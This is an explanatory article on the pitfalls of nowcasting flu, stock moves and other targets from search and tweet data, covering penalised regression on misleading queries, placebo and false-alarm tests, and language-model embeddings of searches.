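Σ (ILI − estimate)² + λ Σ κᵢβᵢ²

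A larger κ penalises a query's coefficient more heavily. The researchers set κ to the query's estimated deceptiveness, or to the square or fourth power of that estimate. The powers widen the gap between trusted and distrusted queries. Another version worked more like a filter, setting κ to 0.1 for queries with an estimate of up to 0.35 and to 1 for the rest.

An invented example with two queries shows what the multiplier does. Query A is about flu and has an estimated deceptiveness of 0.05. Query B is about basketball and has 0.95. Over 150 weeks of training data, both followed flu perfectly. All the series are in standard deviations from their average, so a value of 2 is a typical winter peak. With λ also at 150, the model has to minimise

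150 (1 − β_A − β_B)² + 150 (κ_A β_A² + κ_B β_B²)

The two queries were identical in training, so the fit depends only on the sum of their coefficients. The penalty depends on how the model divides that sum, and it is smallest when the coefficients are in inverse proportion to the multipliers. In plain ridge regression both multipliers are 1, so both queries get a coefficient of 0.33. With multipliers of 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, A's coefficient is 19 times B's, and the two are 0.91 and 0.05.

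Now the two queries come apart:

| Later week | Query A | Query B | Actual flu | Plain ridge | Generalised ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winter peak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| Outbreak outside the basketball season | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Ordinary winter peak with a flu scare in the news | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 4.63 |

When flu arrives out of season, plain ridge regression gets only a third of the way to the right figure, because half its weight is on basketball searches. The generalised version is nearly right. But in the third row, where healthy people are searching for flu, the generalised version is off by far more than plain ridge, because almost all its weight is on the query that sounds relevant. Plain ridge does well in that row partly by luck, since its estimates are generally too low.

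### 225 models

Priedhorsky and colleagues tested the method on US flu figures for the five seasons from 2011–12 to 2015–16. They trained the models on one, two or three of the first three seasons, then kept the coefficients fixed for the last two. In practice one would refit such a model every week, as ARGO does, but they wanted a harder test that would reveal differences between the methods.

Because nobody knows how deceptive a real query is, the researchers also made 500 synthetic features. Each mixed the real flu figures, random noise and systematic noise in proportions that the researchers set. For these features, they counted only the systematic noise as deceptiveness. This noise imitated news coverage, slow changes in public interest and yearly cycles such as the basketball season. Some of it appeared or stopped only after the training seasons, so checking against past flu figures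 could not have detected it.

The researchers also added noise to the deceptiveness estimates by mixing each feature's value with that of another feature picked at random. The random feature's value made up 0, 5, 15, 40 or 100% of the mix. They built 225 models, one for each combination of three kinds of features, three training periods, five noise levels and five versions of the regression.

In the fifth season, the generalised models had a median root mean squared error of 0.35 with good information (0 or 5% random) and 0.41 with bad information (40 or 100% random), compared with 0.46 for plain ridge regression. The researchers concluded that information about deceptiveness helps, and helps more when it is accurate.

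However, half of the models behind the figure of 0.41 had no correct information about deceptiveness, yet their median error was lower than that of plain ridge. One possible reason is that their penalty was weaker. The researchers used the same λ, 150.9, for every model. Each multiplier is 1 in plain ridge regression and at most 1 in the other versions, so the generalised models had a weaker penalty overall, whatever the multipliers were based on. The same effect appears in the first row of the invented example, where plain ridge is too low even in an ordinary winter. Tuning λ separately for each model would have shown how much of the gain came from the weaker penalty. Bad information also carried a risk that doesn't show in the median, since the worst model given it had an error of 2.7, against 0.97 for the worst plain ridge model.

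The gain also depended heavily on the kind of feature. With good information, the generalised models were a median of 2.1 times better than plain ridge on the synthetic features, but only 1.06 times better on search topics, and some topic models were worse than plain ridge. The researchers suggested that search topics gained less because the articles all came from links on the "Influenza" page, which left fewer really deceptive queries to penalise, and because distance on Wikipedia is a rougher guide than the known values of the synthetic features.

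They found the query strings more encouraging. With the penalties, the query strings compared well even with plain ridge regression on topics matched by hand, so a rough automatic measure of meaning may replace some manual work.

Plain ridge is also a fairly weak baseline. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019), a companion study of flu forecasting, used the same 573 Wikipedia-derived queries for the whole country and ten regions. The average error was 0.78 percentage points with ridge regression and 0.52 with LASSO, which used no information about the queries' meaning and kept 17 of them on average. The places and seasons differ, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, switching to a method that can drop queries reduced the error by a third, a larger reduction than the penalties achieved with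 real search topics.

### Letting a language model set the penalties

Category distance was a convenient measure of relatedness in 2019. A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can now rate a feature's relatedness from its name. *LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Goto and colleagues, 2025) used such ratings to give each feature its own penalty in LASSO. This applies the idea of generalised ridge regression with a different measure of meaning.

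Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, tested how inaccurate relevance ratings affect feature selection. They simulated data with 1,000 features, only 20 of which mattered, and rated every feature from 1 to 5. Accurate ratings greatly improved the results. With poor or middling ratings, LLM-Lasso's error was up to 1.64 times that of ordinary LASSO, even though the method uses cross-validation to decide how much to rely on the ratings. In one test with middling ratings, it selected 35.6% of the irrelevant features rated 5 and none of the relevant features rated 1.

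Skinner and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the data when the ratings don't fit them. With random ratings, it did about as well as a method that used none. They applied it to kidney injury after heart surgery rather than to searches, and they acknowledge that in practice nobody knows how good the ratings are. Search data adds a further difficulty, because the method can override a rating only if the rating conflicts with the data during training, and a query that is clearly about flu and has followed it closely for years shows no such conflict.

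### "Flu contagious"

Priedhorsky and colleagues found five queries of this sort: "flu contagious", "influenza contagious", "how long are you contagious", "how long am i contagious" and "when are you contagious". They used ordinary regression to build a separate model on each query, with data from the three seasons from 2011–12 to 2013–14. All five models fitted the CDC's figures well but severely overestimated the peak in each of the next two seasons.

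The paper doesn't explain why the queries failed. Three of them don't mention flu, and someone with a cold or strep throat could have typed them. But the two that do mention flu failed in the same way. As with Flu Trends, people's search habits or Google's suggestions may have changed.

A doctor reading the list would keep "flu contagious". The English filter would probably keep it too, since both words are close to illness and the query had correlated with flu for three years. Generalised ridge regression would give it a light penalty and a large coefficient because it is close to "Influenza", which is what went wrong in the third row of the invented example. Priedhorsky and colleagues were clear that deceptiveness is the risk that a correlation will change, and that it has nothing to do with meaning. Relatedness is a proxy that worked for their data and may not work elsewhere. For these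 five queries, the first warning would have come in the winter of 2014–15, when the estimates rose well above the CDC's figures.

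## Placebo and false-alarm tests

"Flu contagious" made sense as a flu query and had matched the official figures for three winters, but nobody had checked how closely irrelevant queries would have matched them. Researchers can make this comparison with a placebo feature, which they know to be irrelevant and put through the same procedure as the real features, like the dummy pill in a drug trial. If the placebo scores as well as the real features, their scores are poor evidence that they are informative.

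### Tweets about zombies

Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, ran a placebo test on several methods others had used to estimate flu from tweets. They collected 238.5 million tweets from the continental United States over 34 weeks, from October 2011 to May 2012. One set of tweets contained "flu", "cough", "fever" or "headache", and the placebo set contained "zombie", "zed", "undead" or "living dead". They also used all the tweets together, and a set of 1,000 artificial features, each a sine wave of random wavelength with added noise.

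Bodnar and Salathé fitted four models to each set of tweets. The simplest used only the number of tweets in the set. The second used one of the set's 1,000 most common words, the one whose weekly frequency best matched flu in the training weeks. The other two used the weekly frequencies of all 1,000 words, one with ordinary regression and one with a support vector machine, a more flexible method. They tested each model by cross-validation, splitting the weeks into ten blocks at random, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average correlation between the estimates and CDC's figures.

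| Model | Flu tweets | Zombie tweets | All tweets | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Best single word or wave | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Regression on all 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The number of zombie tweets had almost no correlation with flu. But with 1,000 words to choose from, the model found one in the zombie tweets that correlated with flu more closely than any word in the flu tweets. The match came from having so many words to choose from and had little to do with the topic of the tweets. The word may not have been about zombies, since the researchers had left in everyday words like "I" and "have".

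Cross-validation didn't prevent this because the blocks were random, so a model could score well by fitting a smooth curve between neighbouring weeks. Sine waves fit such curves well, and with the support vector machine they performed better than the flu tweets.

Bodnar and Salathé also trained the models on nine regions and tested them on the tenth. Most of the correlations fell, but the best single sine wave still reached 0.67, compared with 0.16 for the best word from the flu tweets. They had given each wave the same wavelength in every region, and flu rises in most regions at about the same time, so a wave that fitted nine regions usually fitted the tenth. Google's queries had to pass a test across regions, but a feature can pass such a test without any connection to flu.

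They proposed using the scores that models get on irrelevant data as a "ground level" for judging other models. By that standard, the support vector machine had learned almost nothing from the flu tweets, since it scored 0.76 on them and 0.74 on the zombie tweets. The test covered only one winter, though, and a zombie word that matched that winter's flu data would probably not match the next winter's.

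### How well the best of 50 million should match

How well unrelated candidates should do by chance can be roughly estimated from the number of candidates searched and the number of independent observations each one has. Google had 50 million candidates and 128 weeks of training data. Suppose that the candidates are all unrelated to flu and to each other, and that every series, including flu, consists of 128 independent draws from a normal distribution.

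As with any unrelated pair of series, √(n − 3) × arctanh(r) roughly follows the standard bell curve, here with n = 128. The best of 50 million should land near the point that only one draw in 50 million exceeds. That is a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and on the bell curve it lies 5.49 standard deviations above the mean. The rest is arithmetic:

√(128 − 3) = 11.18

arctanh(r) = 5.49 / 11.18 = 0.491

r = tanh(0.491) ≈ 0.46

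The best match among 50 million meaningless series would have a correlation of about 0.46. Google's model had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in training, far higher than picking the best of that many meaningless series could produce.

But neither flu nor searches jump about independently from week to week. If both drift so slowly that the 128 weeks contain only as much information as 20 independent observations, √(n − 3) falls to 4.12, arctanh(r) rises to 1.33, and the best match correlates at about 0.87. The Fisher transformation is only approximate with so few observations and so extreme a tail, and the exact distribution gives about 0.91. Either way, nonsense could now match flu about as well as Google's model did. (This leaves out Google's requirement of a match in nine regions.)

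The best match expected by chance falls slowly as the number of candidates shrinks. With 128 independent weeks, cutting the candidates from 50 million to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.46 to 0.27. For the 1,000 words in the zombie tweets, 34 independent weeks would give a best match of about 0.50. To reach 0.80 by chance, the 34 weeks would have to be equivalent to only about 11 independent ones, which is plausible for a single flu season.

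### Random numbers sent to Google

*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) tested random series against real searches by uploading them to Google Correlate before Google shut the tool down. The study used about 500 series of each of six kinds. Four kinds had one number for each US state, and two had one number for each of 630 weeks. Google Correlate returned only queries with a correlation above 0.6, and because the series were random, every match was false.

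The worst results came from random walks, in which each week's value is the last one plus a random step. Of these, 99% had at least one match with a correlation above 0.6. Their best matches averaged 0.87, and the highest was 0.98. One random walk matched many queries about pregnancy, which might well have led someone who saw only the list of queries to look for a reason. All 90 queries recorded for that walk had correlations above 0.93.

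If the 630 weeks had been independent, the best of 50 million queries would have had a correlation of only about 0.22. The same calculation gives the average of 0.87 when there are 20 observations. Google did not say how many queries the tool searched, so the comparison is rough, but twelve years of weekly data seem to have protected against chance correlations about as well as 20 independent observations would.

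Series without drift produced fewer strong matches by chance. When the researchers gave each state an independent number from a uniform distribution, only 22% of the series had a match with a correlation above 0.6, and the highest was 0.70. They also compared a million pairs of normally distributed random series with 50 values each, and the best pair had a correlation of 0.64. The formula predicts about 0.60, so it is a reasonable guide when the observations are independent.

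The same correlation can therefore be significant for one target but not for another. By the researchers' estimate, a correlation of 0.96 is not significant for a target that moves like a random walk, because the best false match exceeds 0.97 in 5% of cases. They recommended simulating series that behave like the target and asked authors to disclose how many candidates they had tried and rejected. A random walk is too strict a comparison for flu, which returns to a low level every summer. A fairer placebo would be an invented epidemic that peaks every winter at a random height and date.

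### Trading on "debt"

*Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets* (2013), by Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley, is the best-known study of searches and the stock market. Stock prices behave much like random walks, but the study tried to predict weekly changes in price, which hardly drift. Its difficulty was the number of search terms it tested, which was 98 on data from 2004 to 2011, according to Warwick Business School's *Tobias Preis finds out if Google can predict the stock market*.

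Each term gave a simple trading rule. If people had searched for it more than in the preceding weeks, the imaginary trader sold the Dow Jones Industrial Average at the start of the next week and bought it back a week later. If searches had fallen, the trader did the opposite. With the word "debt", this would have earned up to 326%. Buying and holding the index would have earned 16%, according to Live Science's *Google Predicts Stock-Market Crashes, Study Suggests*. In that article, Preis advised against using the strategy without very careful testing.

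The result has a plausible explanation. Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Choices*, suggested that people dislike losses more than they like gains, so they look for more information before selling at a low price than before other decisions. Searches about debt would then rise before the market falls, so anyone inspecting the features would have kept "debt".

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, pointed out that the second-best word, after "debt", was "color". They compared the words by t-statistic, the average weekly profit divided by the standard deviation of weekly profits and multiplied by the square root of the number of weeks. For a useless trading rule, this statistic roughly follows the standard normal distribution. "Debt" scored 2.3 and "color" 2.2, a negligible difference, but the press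 discussed only "debt".

The best-match calculation also applies here. About one draw in 98 from a bell curve lands more than 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. If all 98 words had been useless and independent, we would expect the best of them to have scored about as well as "debt" did.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed then collected search data for 200 ailments, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all of which they believed people knew about before 2004. They applied nearly the same rule to a fund that follows the S&P 500, another US share index. The last column of the table gives the score that we would expect one useless word in a list of that length to exceed.

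| List | Words | Best word | Worst word | Best expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailments | 200 | "bone cancer", 2.4 | "multiple sclerosis", −2.1 | 2.6 |
| Classic cars | 100 | "Shelby GT 500", 2.4 | "Chevrolet Impala", −1.9 | 2.3 |
| Arcade games | 100 | "Moon Patrol", 2.7 | "Moon Buggy", −2.1 | 2.3 |
| The original study's words | 98 | "investment", 2.0 | "labor", −1.5 | 2.3 |

Each of the three placebo lists contained a word that performed better than every word in the financial list. "Debt" was no longer among the top three. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the number of past weeks in the comparison, "Moon Patrol" also gave higher and steadier scores than "debt". They attributed this to luck, but someone who found the same pattern for a financial word could have taken it as evidence of a robust effect.

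Someone reading the list of words can tell that "Moon Patrol" is silly and "debt" is reasonable, but not that a reasonable word has done no better than the silly ones. A word's plausible meaning can even mislead the reader into explaining a result that needs no explanation.

The choice of words had another problem. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's follow-up, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), noted that the original team had used Google Sets, a service that suggested related words. For "finance", its suggestions included "debt". Nobody could use the service to find which words had been related to finance in 2004, so the suggestions may have reflected the financial crisis of 2008, which the trading rule was then supposed to have predicted.

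Some evidence favoured the original study. Its words tended to have positive scores as a group, and Moat and colleagues report that words used more often in the *Financial Times* than on the internet as a whole were more strongly related to later market moves. A pattern across 98 words is better evidence than the best word's score. However, when Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed averaged the rule's results over all the words and over comparison periods of 1 to 100 weeks, the t-statistic was only 0.37 after trading costs, and the rule earned nothing from 2011 onwards.

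They reported in 2013 that other keywords, applied to suitable shares, did give profitable strategies. The 2014 paper compared such searches with past prices, which any trader already has. For shares in the S&P 100, their system earned 0.183% a week using searches for company names and a few other simple keywords, 0.169% using past prices and 0.171% using both. The searches seemed to contain information, but no more than the prices did.

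Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, reran the "debt" rule from January 2008 to March 2017. It earned 95%, compared with 61% for holding the index, and random trading had an 11.7% chance of doing better. The rule worked mainly between late 2008 and mid-2010, and its returns levelled off after 2012. They still described their work as a replication because of a new strategy, which picked fresh words from Google Correlate every week. It earned 499% before trading costs, and random trading had less than a 0.1% chance of beating that.

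Tossing a coin for each trade is an easier control to beat than a placebo word. It shows how lucky a single strategy would have to be to do as well, but it does not account for the settings that Zhong and Raghib tuned on the early part of the same record, or for what their procedure would have earned from irrelevant queries. Running the whole procedure on searches about arcade games would have tested both.

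### Choosing a placebo

Moat and her colleagues had included a placebo test in a related study, *Quantifying Wikipedia Usage Patterns Before Stock Market Moves*. They applied the trading rule to views of financial articles and then to views of 233 articles about actors and filmmakers. They made sure that the second group had enough traffic to rule out a lack of data as the reason for a failure, and its articles averaged 5.4 million views each, compared with 1.4 million for the financial ones. Views of the financial articles tended to rise before the market fell, but views of the articles about actors and filmmakers showed no such relationship.

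Comparing the financial articles with the actors' articles was a better design than comparing the best words, because it used the returns from every article in each group. It makes luck or a programming error a less likely explanation. But the study ran from December 2007 to April 2012, a period that included a financial crisis. Such a crisis sends people to many financial articles at once and to very few about actors, so the comparison would not have shown whether the result depended on that one crisis.

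A placebo has to share the pattern that researchers suspect is causing the spurious correlation. Basketball queries are a good placebo for a flu model because they also follow the winter. If searches for "flu symptoms" don't predict flu better than basketball queries do, the model may only be detecting winter. Searches for classic cars would be a poor placebo because they have no winter peak. They could fail to match flu for that reason alone, and the real queries would look good by comparison.

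A feature that beats a placebo can still fail later, because the comparison uses the same past data as the model. "Flu contagious" could have beaten every placebo before it failed. A useful feature can also lose to a placebo. The word "flu" in a tweet has a real connection to illness, even if some word from the zombie tweets happened to track one flu season more closely.

### Simulated false alarms

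Researchers can simulate a change in people's behaviour to see how a model responds, rather than waiting for a real change. *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages* (Culotta, 2010) did this with 570 million tweets from September 2009 to May 2010. A model that counted tweets containing "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat" had a correlation of about 0.95 with the CDC's figures for weeks outside the data used to fit it.

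Tweets containing "flu shot" also had a correlation above 0.90. Culotta considered the phrase a bad feature because a vaccine recall or a new policy could make it surge without more people falling ill. After removing messages about swine flu, Culotta also removed those that mentioned shots, vaccines or the flu season or contained a link. The correlation fell by 0.02 on the training weeks and rose by 0.01 on the later ones. The usual scores did not reveal the vulnerability to false alarms because none had happened in those months.

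Culotta's remedy was a classifier, a small model that estimates from the words of a message whether the writer is reporting an illness. To train it, Culotta labelled 206 messages by hand, 160 of them as real reports. The classifier was right 84% of the time in cross-validation, only a modest improvement on the 78% that would have come from calling every message a real report. One version of the flu model weighted each message by the probability that it was a real report, and the other counted only messages with a probability above one half.

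For the simulation, Culotta took 1,000 misleading messages, mostly from news services, and added copies of them to the last five weeks of data. The number added in successive weeks was 0, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000. For comparison, about 10,800 messages a week in the original data contained the word "flu". The keyword model had a mean squared error of 0.077. Adding the classifier reduced this by 55%, to 0.035, in the version with weights and by 70%, to 0.023, in the version with a cut-off, while barely changing the correlation in ordinary weeks. With 100,000 extra messages, all three models falsely indicated an outbreak.

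The reduction applies to the false alarm Culotta chose. News reports and personal messages are worded differently, so a classifier can learn to separate them. It would have more trouble identifying healthy people who read the news and write that they must be coming down with something. Search queries are even harder to classify, because a query like "flu symptoms" contains almost no evidence of whether the searcher is ill.

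*Twitter improves influenza forecasting* describes classifiers trained only on the content of messages, without any past flu figures. Unlike a method that picks words matching the flu curve, such a classifier cannot pick up basketball just because its season overlaps with flu season, although the real reports of illness it finds may still include many colds.

### Reversed and planted signals

Some recent studies have included such controls from the start. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) studied eight pairs of time series, each made up of a Google query and a COVID-19 figure. They forecast each series up to 14 days ahead, first from its own past and then with the other series added. They tested both directions because searches can rise before official case counts or in response to news about them.

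Adding US searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error in forecasting cases by about 10%, while adding cases made forecasts of the searches about 2% worse. This is what one would expect if many of the people searching had the symptom and were counted as cases only later. Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests about 7% worse, while adding that share improved forecasts of the searches by about 2%, so people may have been reacting to the outbreak. That 2% improvement is weak evidence because the effect was positive in only 54% of the time windows, and neither search term's results establish a cause.

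Searches for "flu" and cases of COVID-19 served as a rough placebo pair, rough because someone with COVID-19 might well search for flu. Adding the searches made the case forecasts about 15% worse, as it should with a placebo. But Velichko and Mahmoud also used a second measure, based on how the spread of forecast errors changes as the forecast reaches further ahead. The flu pair scored above zero on it in both directions, so they did not treat its score as evidence of a specific link. The same caution should apply to "covid test", which came second in their overall ranking almost entirely because of this measure.

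A control can also test whether a procedure would detect a real effect. Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *SignalAudit-QD*, asked whether the number of AI patents published each month helps forecast US searches for 20 terms related to AI. They compared two models identical except for the patent data. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, the average error was 3.151 points with the patent data and 3.150 without it.

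Another control used patent data that was two years out of date. In an early version, the old patents appeared to make the forecasts worse, but the effect disappeared once the lag handled the ends of the record correctly.

Finally, they altered the search data so that searches depended on earlier patents by a known amount, and ran the comparison again. The procedure detected the link when a typical change in patents moved searches by 2 points, but missed it at 1 point and below. It could therefore have missed a real effect of 1 point, about a third of the model's average error.

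## Search data summarised by a language model

The flu models described so far took in queries or words that a person could read, though sometimes only in groups. In *Compressing Search with Language Models*, Mulc and Steele (2024) instead gave their model a list of 512 numbers for each week. The list summarises searches for about two million queries related to colds and flu, and no query has its own weight. Mulc and Steele, both at Google, argue that people can still interpret the model by running it on one query at a time.

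### Adding up embeddings

A language model first turns every query into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The English flu study had used embeddings mainly to decide which queries to keep, but here they become the data. Mulc and Steele multiply each query's embedding by the number of searches for it that week and add up the results:

weekly vector = Σ (searches for the query) × (embedding of the query)

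They rescale this vector to length 1 as well, which leaves only its direction. A neural network, P, turns the direction into a number between 0 and 1, and the estimate is

estimate = (total searches) × P(direction)

Some regional versions also multiply by a constant for each region.

An invented example with three queries and two-number embeddings shows the steps.

| | Embedding | Searches, summer week | Searches, winter week |
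|---|---|---|---|
| "flu symptoms" | (1, 0) | 150 | 500 |
| "cough syrup" | (0, 1) | 200 | 200 |
| "flu or cold" | (0.6, 0.8) | 250 | 500 |
| Total searches | | 600 | 1,200 |
| Weekly vector | | (300, 400) | (800, 600) |
| Direction | | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

If there were 60 cases of flu in the summer week and 480 in the winter week, the network would have to return 0.1 for the summer direction and 0.4 for the winter one. One function that does this is logit(P) = 8.96 × (first number) − 7.57.

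The sum loses information about individual queries. In the example, 100 searches for "flu or cold" add (60, 80) to the vector, the same as 60 searches for "flu symptoms" and 80 for "cough syrup" combined. With two million queries and 512 numbers, nobody can recover what people typed from a weekly vector. Mulc and Steele acknowledge that adding may average out important details. They also tried recording how each of the 512 numbers was distributed across the week's searches, but the error rose from 5.5% to 6.9%.

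### One test season

Mulc and Steele trained the model on national flu figures from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on the 2022–23 season. They compared its average percentage error with the errors Lampos and colleagues had published for older methods.

| Method | Seasons tested | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends, rebuilt | 2008 to 2013 | 9.5% to 33.1% |
| Elastic Net on queries | 2008 to 2013 | 9.8% to 15.1% |
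| Gaussian process on queries | 2008 to 2013 | 9.4% to 14.6% |
| Past flu figures only | 2008 to 2013 | 6.7% to 14.3% |
| Gaussian process and past flu figures | 2008 to 2013 | 5.0% to 8.6% |
| Logistic regression on the weekly vector | 2022–23 | 24.9% |
| Ordinary neural network on the weekly vector | 2022–23 | 7.3% |
| Mulc and Steele's model | 2022–23 | 5.5% |

An error of 5.5% is very good for a model that uses no past flu figures, but it comes from only one season, while the older methods have a range of errors because they were tested on several. Testing the rebuilt Flu Trends on its best season alone would have given an error of 9.5% and missed the season with 33.1%. Mulc and Steele repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed the error by about 0.4 points, but this measures variation between training runs, not between seasons. They also report an error of 3.9% for the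 settings that did best on the test season, but nobody could have known beforehand which settings those would be.

The season was a fairly hard test for a model that might have learned to predict flu from the date. Mulc and Steele use 15 November 2022 as their example of a day with peak flu rates, and US flu usually peaks later. The training data also covered the winter of 2020–21, when flu almost disappeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the date alone would have been a poor guide. Most of the model's error came from overestimating the height of the peak.

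The new formula could repeat the mistake Flu Trends made in 2012–13. If news coverage doubled the searches for every query, the direction would stay the same and the estimate would double. The total matters a great deal in practice, since the error rose to 12.4% when Mulc and Steele left it out. They recommend caution and further testing, and don't regard the model as a substitute for ordinary disease reporting.

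Mulc and Steele used the same approach to estimate US car sales from more than ten million vehicle-related queries. In a six-month test, the model explained 75% of the week-to-week variance, compared with 58% when it used Google's search categories instead of embeddings. For monthly sales it explained 91%, though six months contain only six separate monthly totals. Mulc and Steele found this fit remarkable because the model had no controls for the time of year, but searches can themselves indicate the time of year. Mulc, Anderson and colleagues (2025) note in *NNN*, a later paper on marketing, that Google searches capture seasonal effects.

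### The score of "benzonatate"

To interpret the flu model, Mulc and Steele gave it the embedding of each query in the data, one at a time, as if it were a weekly vector, and ranked the queries by the network's output. Searches for the cough medicine "benzonatate" had inflated the rebuilt Flu Trends estimates in 2011–12. Mulc and Steele report that the model learned to ignore this query without anyone removing it.

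Their table of examples doesn't establish this. It lists each query's percentile, counted from the top, so a small number means a high score. "Efluenza" is at 0.04, "flu vactination" at 0.95 and "flu & pneumonia" at 1.74, while "runny nose puffy eyes" and "post nasal drip spitting" are both at 99.90. The cough medicine appears only under the misspelling "benzonate", at 38.51, so about 61% of the queries scored lower.

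The table gives only ranks, so a query with a middling rank could still have a score near zero if most queries do. The table also has no entry for the correct spelling, which caused the earlier problem.

In a model like this, a query can affect the estimate even if its score is zero, and a low-scoring query can act as evidence against flu. In the invented example, "cough syrup" on its own has the direction (0, 1), and the network gives it a score of 0.0005. But removing its 200 searches from the winter week changes the vector to (800, 400) and raises the estimate from 480 cases to about 610, because those searches had shifted the vector's direction towards summer.

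The removal test that Lampos and colleagues used on Flu Trends would take little computation here, because removing a query only means subtracting its share from the weekly vector and the total. Mulc and Steele had the search counts needed for the test, but they report only the scores.

Most of the model's highest-scoring examples contain "flu", including ones about vaccination and official advice, while descriptions of a runny nose are at the bottom of the ranking. People may search for "flu vactination" before flu arrives, as with "flu vaccine nhs" in the English study, but the score can't show this because it depends only on a query's embedding, not on when or how often people searched for it. "Summer flu ohio" is in the top 0.3%, probably because its words resemble those of other flu queries.

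### Scoring a week made of one query

A query's score is what the network would return for a week in which everyone typed that query and nothing else. No such week was in the training data, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates from real weeks. In the invented example, the function above gives "flu symptoms" a score of 0.8. A more flexible network could match both weeks exactly and still give it 0.05, because neither week's direction was near (1, 0).

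The scores also don't add up to the model's estimates. Multiplying each score by its number of searches and adding the results gives about 450 cases for the winter week, close to the model's 480, but 145 for the summer week, when the model estimated 60. People searched for "flu or cold" twice as often in winter, but it scores only 0.1 because its embedding happens to match the summer direction.

Scores would add up exactly if the model scored each query before summing. Mulc and Steele say they were inspired by a linear model of this kind. The order of scoring and summing doesn't matter for a linear function, but it does for a neural network. They calculated that scoring ten million queries separately for each of about a thousand days would require reading about 200 petabytes of data during training, whereas the daily vectors take up two megabytes.

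Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes*, used a simulation to test how well models trained on groups work for individuals. They knew each individual's true value but gave the models only group totals. One model learned from each group's averaged inputs and then made estimates for individuals, much as Mulc and Steele's does for queries. Its loss was above 2.4, worse than the 2.22 from giving every member of a group the same value. This shows that the method can fail, but the simulation used different data and a different kind of model, so the method may still have worked for flu.

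Mulc and Steele found a milder problem when they applied a version of the model trained on national data, without the search total, to individual states. Its average error was 55%, compared with 32% for a version trained on states. The correlations were closer, at 0.78 and 0.83 respectively, and Mulc and Steele considered the 0.78 surprisingly good. But a state's weekly searches still mix many queries and resemble the national mixture far more than any single query does.

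The scores are hard to judge, as an example from car sales shows. Mulc and Steele grouped similar queries and coloured each group by its average score. Queries about the Toyota 4Runner and about all-wheel and four-wheel drive had similar embeddings but very different scores. The network may have found a real difference between people choosing a car and people reading about one, or it may have generalised badly. A record of how many sales each query led to could settle the question, but none exists.

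Despite this, Mulc, Anderson and colleagues present such probing as a way for advertisers to judge keywords. Their model feeds advertising data and weekly vectors built from about eight million queries into a larger neural network that estimates sales. They also built simulated data in which they knew how many sales each advertising channel had caused. A similar simulation with known effects for individual queries would directly test the scores.

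### A summer day and a winter day

In an appendix to their paper, Mulc and Steele compared the vectors for 15 July and 15 November 2022. They grouped similar queries into clusters and found the clusters nearest to each day's vector. For July these were "cough suppressant" and "benzonate cough", and for November they were "flu" and "flu pneumonia".

This may explain why "benzonate" did not score near the top. In July, the mix of searches leaned towards coughs while flu was rare, so training could have led the network to return low values for that mix. The medicine's name may have become associated with a season when flu is rare.

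The comparison can't show whether the model tracks flu levels or the time of year, because the two days differed in both. Comparing two November days, one with a lot of flu and one with little, would separate the two effects. The training period included such a pair, in 2019 and 2020, although the pandemic had also changed what people searched for.

### Location as a confounder

Google has also built a general-purpose summary of places. In *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*, Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024) started with the 1,000 queries that were popular in the most US postal codes in July 2022. They recorded how often people in each postal code made each query, then removed the text of the queries from all later analysis. They did not use a language model, so their model never took the meaning of the words into account.

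They combined the counts with data on local businesses, how busy those businesses were, weather and air quality. A neural network compressed the data for each place, along with data from neighbouring places, into 330 numbers. It had to reconstruct the search counts from the first 128 numbers, the business data from the next 128 and the environmental data from the last 74. Other researchers can then use these numbers as inputs to a simple model of whatever they want to estimate.

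Agarwal and colleagues tested the 128 search numbers alone on 27 targets, including some that searches have no obvious way to measure. The table's first two columns give the share of variance explained (R²) in counties or states left out of the fitting. The third gives the average correlation across postal codes within a county, for models fitted only to county figures.

| Target | New counties (R²) | New states (R²) | Within a county (r) |
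|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Tree cover | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Median income | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Health, average of 21 measures | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Elevation is an accidental placebo test. A model can use the search numbers to estimate it well across the country but hardly at all within a county, so the numbers probably indicate roughly where a place is, and the model infers elevation from that. Location is the confounder, as winter was for flu. Estimates of health and income are much better within counties, which suggests that searches do carry information about the people in a postal code. However, the health figures were themselves CDC estimates, calculated partly from census data, and a model could match them by picking up the same demographic patterns.

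Google now sells these embeddings to businesses. Google's *About Population Dynamics Insights data* explains that customers can't see the queries and that no single number corresponds to a keyword such as "coffee". Customers can remove a whole block to find out, for instance, whether searches predict sales better than weather does. In the 2024 design, though, the network calculated every block from all the data sources together, so the search block could contain some information about the weather.

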